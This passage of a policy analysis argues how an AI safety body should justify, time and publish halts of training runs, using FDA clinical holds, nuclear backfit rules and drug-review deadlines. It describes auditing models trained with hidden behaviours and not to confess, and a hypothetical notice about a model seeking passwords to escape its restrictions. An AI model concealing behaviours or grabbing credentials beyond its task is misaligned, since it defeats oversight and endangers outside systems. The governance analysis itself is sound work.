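Reviewers can plant only the flaws they have thought of, and how they plant them also affects the score. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and tested an automated auditor on them. The auditor did better with models that had learned the behaviour from specially written documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the task harder. A safety body could therefore score well or badly because of the method its reviewers used to plant the flaws. Flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones.

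Good results on familiar flaws are also weak evidence that a body can prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a body halts 95% of runs with ordinary flaws, each of which would cause a loss of 100, but never recognises a new kind of danger that would cause a loss of 10,000. If 5 in every 100 dangerous runs are of the new kind, the body will miss all 5 of them and about 5 of the other 95. The missed ordinary flaws will cause a loss of about 475, and the new ones a loss of 50,000. Reviewers who tested the body only on ordinary flaws would measure a hit rate of 95% and miss the source of 99% of the losses.

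More planted cases of the same kind would not correct this, and a bonus tied to the score could make it worse by drawing members' attention to the flaws in the test. Reviewers could reserve some planted cases for unfamiliar dangers invented by outside researchers, and exclude them from the bonus. The body would probably do badly on these cases, and might halt more sound models while it learned.

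## Making the body justify its halts, and setting deadlines

Reviewers judge a safety body's rulings weeks or months later, but a duty to justify a halt applies while the run is still paused, when a good objection can still get it restarted. A rule could require the body to give its reasons, show that the halt's benefits outweigh its harms, or decide by a certain date. These duties are separate, since a regulator can explain a bad decision fully and on time. American regulators have worked under rules of each kind for decades.

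### The FDA's clinical holds

Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA an application and waits 30 days. The trial may then begin unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. A clinical hold is the closest existing parallel to halting a training run, because it stops development rather than sale.

The regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, limits the grounds for a hold. In the text on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the main grounds for stopping a first trial in people are an unreasonable and significant risk of harm, unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug, and too little information to assess the risk. The FDA can also stop a later trial if its design is clearly too poor to answer its own question. The procedure has five steps:

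1. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company.
2. The head of the review division orders the hold, by telephone if necessary, names the trials it covers and briefly explains why.
3. A full written explanation follows within 30 days.
4. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift or keep the hold, again with reasons.
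5. The company can ask for reconsideration. If all its trials of the drug stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

If the FDA misses the deadline in the fourth step, the trial still can't restart.

The FDA explained these choices in its 1987 rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. One commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold, and another wanted holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA refused both because its reviewers had so little time before a trial could begin, and it extended its own deadline for written reasons from 15 days to 30. But it set itself a higher standard of proof for holds over a trial's design than for holds over patients' safety. It accepted a "substantial burden" of showing that a design flaw was critical, and it gave up design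 objections to first trials so as not to impede innovation.

In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug centre put 125 of 1,410 new applications on hold, or 8.9%. More than half of those became active within a year. Holds on cell and gene therapies can last longer. Thirty-three of these holds became public between 2020 and 2022, and the FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. If halting a training run for 60 days loses 5% of the run's benefit, halting it for 6.2 months loses about 16% at the same rate.

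The number of holds has varied widely under the same duty to give reasons. At the FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, the share of applications on hold fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). The official credited earlier meetings with companies, new internal procedures and staff training. Better applications may also have helped, but the fall suggests that the centre could have resolved many of the earlier cases by talking to the company instead of imposing a hold. Meanwhile, holds on ordinary drugs, under the same regulation, reached a 12-year high, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports.

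In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2023), two members of Congress complained that holds had risen by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while requests to run trials had risen by only 43%. They asked the FDA how many gene-therapy trials it had stopped and how quickly it let them resume, whereas half a century earlier Schmidt could find no congressional committee that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. The biologics centre's rate had begun to fall before the letter, so the letter can't explain the whole change.

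The two members also warned the centre not to use holds to gain more time for review. The rule makes this tempting because a reviewer who has not finished by the thirtieth day must either let the trial start or stop it, and stopping it is safer for the reviewer.

### Publishing the refusals

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. Until 2025 it usually published these letters only if it later approved the drug, so the public mostly heard the company's version. According to HMP Global Learning Network (2025), a 2015 FDA analysis found that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, and 40% of the time failed to mention that the agency wanted a new trial.

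In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that all of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that most were already public. In September the agency went further, releasing 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) calls this a significant change of policy. RAPS (2025) reported one attorney's fear that it might break the agency's own disclosure rules.

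Publishing the reasons for refusing a drug can make the blame officials face more accurate. Patients can see what is holding up the drug and dispute it, so officials face more blame when patients miss out on its benefits. Officials can also point to the evidence when a company calls them timid. It is too early to know whether the FDA's refusals have improved.

A safety body has the same reason to publish, since the laboratory would otherwise give the only account of each halt. But its findings can be more dangerous to publish than a refusal letter, because an account of how a model got past its restrictions could help an attacker, at least until the laboratory repairs the fault. The body could immediately announce each halt, with its grounds and length, and release the technical details after the repair.

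### The nuclear backfit rule

The FDA has to explain a hold but does not have to show that the hold is worth the delay. The NRC, by contrast, must show that a backfit, meaning a new requirement on a plant it has already approved, is worth its cost. Under 10 CFR 50.109, the backfit must substantially increase overall protection, by enough to justify the direct and indirect costs. The staff's analysis has to include the cost of shutting the plant down or delaying its construction.

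Neither test applies if the NRC needs the change to ensure adequate protection of the public, to redefine what adequate protection means, or to make a plant comply with existing rules. A federal appeals court insisted on the first exemption in 1987, striking down an earlier version of the rule because it seemed to let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version.

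After the Fukushima accident, the NRC used both routes. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators, and called this necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefit justified the cost. Later that year its staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of reactors with containments like Fukushima's. The staff estimated that the measurable benefits were less than the cost, but argued that uncertainty about severe accidents justified the filters anyway. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013, asked for more study of the filters, and dropped them in 2015.

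Whether that decision was right depends on how much one trusts the estimated chance of a meltdown. A cost test takes that estimate as given, so if analysts underrate a danger, the same error will make a safeguard against it fail the test.

Officials can also stretch the exemptions. In 2015 NRC staff told the owner of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois to correct a supposed breach of existing rules on pressure valves. The owner replied that the NRC had approved its approach years earlier, so the demand was a new requirement, and it won its appeal in 2016. A safety body with an exemption for urgent or catastrophic dangers would have a similar incentive to describe ordinary worries as catastrophic, and someone would need the power to overrule it.

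A joint laboratory could use a backfit rule for runs that the body has already cleared. Suppose the body cleared a run with a 0.5% risk, below a published limit of 1%, and now wants an extra safeguard that would delay the run by 20 days. The delay loses about 0.017 of the run's benefit. With *L* at 100 times *B*, a safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.3% is worth 0.2 of that benefit and easily passes, while one that cuts it to 0.49% is worth 0.01 and fails. If new tests put the risk at 2%, the run would exceed the limit, and the body could stop it without weighing the reduction in risk against the delay.

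Requiring a "substantial" increase in protection would rule out some worthwhile safeguards. A two-day safeguard that removes 0.005 percentage points of risk is worth three times what it costs, but nobody would call the increase in protection substantial. The NRC has good reason to avoid small changes, since each means altering a finished plant. Laboratories can often change software cheaply, so the cost test alone would suit them better.

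### Deadlines for drug reviews

Neither duty stops an official from taking too long. Congress dealt with that problem in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which had companies pay fees to fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months, later cut to ten, and 90% of priority applications within six. The FDA can meet a target by refusing a drug, and a drug is not automatically approved if the FDA takes too long. The pressure to meet the targets comes from the fees, which lapse every five years unless Congress renews them.

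Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated what patients and companies gained from faster reviews in the law's first decade. They valued the earlier sales at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. For the losses, they attributed to faster reviews all the estimated harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and put that harm at 56,000 life-years at most.

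The losses are estimates of the years of life people lost, while the gains are money, $7 billion to $11 billion of which went to the companies. The $7 billion to $20 billion that went to patients is equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. Counting only the patients' share, the gains are still larger than the losses, but only slightly at the low end.

Deadlines may also rush reviewers into approving unsafe drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that the law had caused FDA approvals to bunch in the weeks before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, of drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the first figure could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult drugs also take longer to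 review, so many of them would be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed.

FDA staff replied that the data contained errors, and they did not find the pattern in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction but stood by their conclusion. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. Records of the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that this happened because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

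The overall rate of drug withdrawals changed little after the law. The GAO reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before it and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. So deadlines probably did some harm in rushed cases without making the whole system much less safe. A safety body could reduce the rush by setting a date for each stage of its work, so that hard questions come up before the last week.

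### When the time runs out

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. One of the main complaints about the American government's review of new AI models is that it has no such rule. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models it covers. The White House has not published the framework, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies know its details.

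In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle but objects that outsiders cannot tell when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension, or what happens at the end. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had gone through a two-week restricted release, and an export-control order had shut down Anthropic's models for 19 days. She wants published thresholds, a maximum period, written reasons and an appeal to another authority. She also wants the developer to be free to release its model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

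The government can publish thresholds without revealing how it tests models. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long set public limits on key length while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* adds that secret criteria favour the few companies that know them. This problem is simpler for a joint laboratory, since its staff and its safety body can read the same criteria.

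Letting a run proceed when the time expires is riskier than extending the halt. If a run with a 3% chance of an accident restarts because the body missed a date, the expected loss is about 2. A needless 60-day extension loses 0.05, so one such lapse does as much harm as about 40 needless extensions. The default also wouldn't reliably force a decision, because the body could keep restarting the clock. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly restarting a 60-day clock, and members of Congress suspected FDA reviewers of using holds in much the same way.

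Under the opposite default, where training stays halted unless the body acts, an overcautious body can block training by doing nothing. The body could avoid both problems by making each halt expire on a fixed date unless at least two members sign a new notice with current reasons. Two signatures are easy to get when the danger is serious. To extend a halt, members who no longer believe in the danger would have to sign a claim that reviewers can later check.

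### Asking for more as the halt goes on

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the duty to justify a halt should grow the longer the halt lasts. Any member of the technical staff could ask a designated colleague to stop a run immediately. That colleague would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Whoever asked for the halt might have to send a report to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. She compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it.

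Her rule requires more senior approval for a longer halt, but it doesn't require anyone to weigh the halt against the harm the delay would cause. A longer halt may even be easier to keep up once the case reaches the board, because resuming training is one of her examples of a decision that should need a supermajority. A minority of the board could therefore keep the run stopped without giving a reason.

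The body's duty to justify a halt could instead depend on how damaging the halt is. The table uses the same rate as before, 0.05 for 60 days, and sets *L* at 100 times *B*. The last column is an illustration, not part of her proposal.

| Length of halt | Accident risk it has to remove | What the body has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 2.9 million | One sentence from any staff member |
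| One day | 1 in 120,000 | A paragraph and a senior signature |
| One week | 1 in 17,000 | The suspected fault and the evidence for it |
| 60 days | 1 in 2,000 | A full notice with estimates, signed by a majority |

Almost any honest worry justifies halting training for an hour. Nobody can estimate a risk of one in 2.9 million, so it would be pointless to ask the body for a calculation before so short a halt.

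### A sample halt notice

The notice below concerns a hypothetical training run with an expected benefit of $10 billion. A five-member body has found signs that the model is trying to get around its restrictions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and scope | Run 14, reinforcement learning. All training stops from 3 to 24 March (21 days). |
| Suspected danger | The model is learning to find passwords and could use them to break into outside systems. |
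| Evidence | It searched for passwords it did not need in 4 of 200 tests last week. A copy from two weeks earlier did so in none of 200. |
| Innocent explanation | A faulty test may have left passwords in plain view. |
| Estimated probability | 30% that the fault is real (members' estimates run from 10% to 50%). If it is, a 2% chance of a serious accident. Overall risk: 0.6%. |
| Expected harm | An accident would do about 100 times as much harm as the run would do good. |
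| What the halt should achieve | An 80% chance of finding and repairing a real fault, which cuts the risk to 0.12%. Expected harm falls by $4.8 billion. |
| Cost of delay | $175 million, of which about $115 million is for idle chips. |
| Smaller measure considered | Cutting off network access while training continues. Rejected because it would take 18 days to set up. |
| What would lift the halt | Staff find and repair the cause, and the model then passes 200 new tests without searching for passwords. |
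| Expiry | Training resumes on 24 March unless two members sign a new notice. |
| Dissent | One member would have let training continue with closer monitoring. |

The evidence is modest. If both copies of the model behaved alike, all four incidents would still occur in the newer copy's tests about 6% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The halt is justified anyway, because it should prevent 27 times as much harm as the delay causes. To oppose the halt, a critic who accepts the other figures would have to put the chance of a real fault at about 1% or less, or the harm from an accident at less than four times the benefit of the run.

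The body could not have halted this run permanently on the same evidence, because the 0.6% risk is below the 1% threshold. An extension would also be hard to justify. If staff search for 21 days and find nothing, the chance of a real fault drops from 30% to about 8%, and the accident risk drops to about 0.16%. If another 21 days of searching would find only a tenth of the faults that the first search missed, the extension would be worth $158 million and cost $175 million, so the run should resume.

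Most of these figures are guesses, and a notice can make them look more reliable than they are. Members could also decide on a halt first and then pick estimates to support it. But a critic can dispute a figure of 30%, and reviewers can compare it with what the search finds. They can't do this if the body only says it has "serious concerns".

### Urgent halts and missing data

A duty to justify halts could make staff hesitate when they need to act fast. The FDA avoids the delay by letting officials order a hold by telephone and explain it later, but they may still fear having to defend a false alarm. An hour's halt of the sample run costs about $350,000, so 100 false alarms would cost about $35 million, which would be worthwhile if the halts removed even a one in 29,000 chance of an accident. The laboratory should therefore not penalise anyone for a short halt made in good faith. Hastings-Woodhouse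 recognises that a saboteur could abuse this freedom, and suggests that staff could instead only request a pause. She still considers it safer to let them halt the run immediately, with senior approval for anything longer than an hour.

A more serious objection is that the laboratory has most of the data and experts, so it could win arguments even when it is wrong. American chemical regulators have had this problem. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to one. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because the agency had not shown that the old one posed a significant risk. The agency gathered more evidence and issued the same limit in 1987. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposure above one part per million between 1978 and 1987 would cause 30 to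 490 deaths from leukaemia.

The FDA's regulation allows a hold when there is too little information to assess the risk, so a company that withholds data hurts its own case. A safety body needs the same power, but this ground for a halt is also the easiest to abuse, because the body can always ask for one more test. The body should have to name the missing information, explain how that information could change the ruling, and accept or reject it within a fixed time.

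### Do such duties paralyse agencies?

American lawyers have argued since the early 1990s that having to justify decisions "ossifies" agencies, so that they make fewer rules or none. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst (1990) described how the federal road safety agency lost several court cases and turned from setting new standards for cars to recalling defective ones. In 1991 a court also overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. The agency completed no other ban under the same provision before Congress changed the law in 2016.

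Broader studies found much less of an effect. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010) examined federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that procedural duties generally did not stop agencies from acting or delay them unreasonably. But they could study only the rules that agencies attempted. Rules that officials gave up on because they expected to lose in court left no record, and reviewers have the same difficulty with halted runs.

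Both findings can be true because the duties differ so much. The asbestos ban covered a whole industry, and the agency had to defend it in court against well-funded opponents, on a record that had taken ten years to build. A clinical hold covers one company's trials and needs only a telephone call and a letter. That duty did not stop the FDA from imposing holds often; it averaged 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, according to the Office of Rep. Guthrie. The NRC issued its first orders within a year of Fukushima, although it relied on the exemption from the cost test.

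A halt notice would be closer to the clinical hold, as long as the halt stays in force during any dispute. If the laboratory could keep training during an appeal, it would have a strong reason to appeal, and the body might spend more time defending its halts than looking for dangers.

### Who has to prove what

Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases put the burden of proof on the laboratory, which has the data. But if nobody can write a complete safety case for a very advanced model, the body could halt every run without giving any reason of its own.

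Putting the whole burden of proof on the body has the opposite defect. There have been too few runs for the body to prove that a new kind of run has an accident risk above 1%, or for the laboratory to prove that the risk is lower, so whichever side has the burden will lose.

The two sides could instead divide the work. The laboratory would supply the test results and answer questions about them, and the body would state what it fears, how likely it thinks this is and what would change its mind. Neither would have to prove anything beyond doubt, and the body would rule on its best estimate. A reasonable suspicion would be enough to justify the first days of a halt, but after a few weeks the body would have to show that continuing the halt was still reducing risk by enough to outweigh the harm from the delay.

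That schedule suits accidents that people can repair. For an irreversible accident, *L* could be 100,000 times *B*, and a 60-day halt would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of one in two million. The body could almost never show so small a reduction, so if its duty to justify a halt kept growing, it would eventually have to release the most dangerous runs. For these runs, the laboratory should carry the burden of proof for as long as the halt lasts, and an outside panel should decide which runs qualify.
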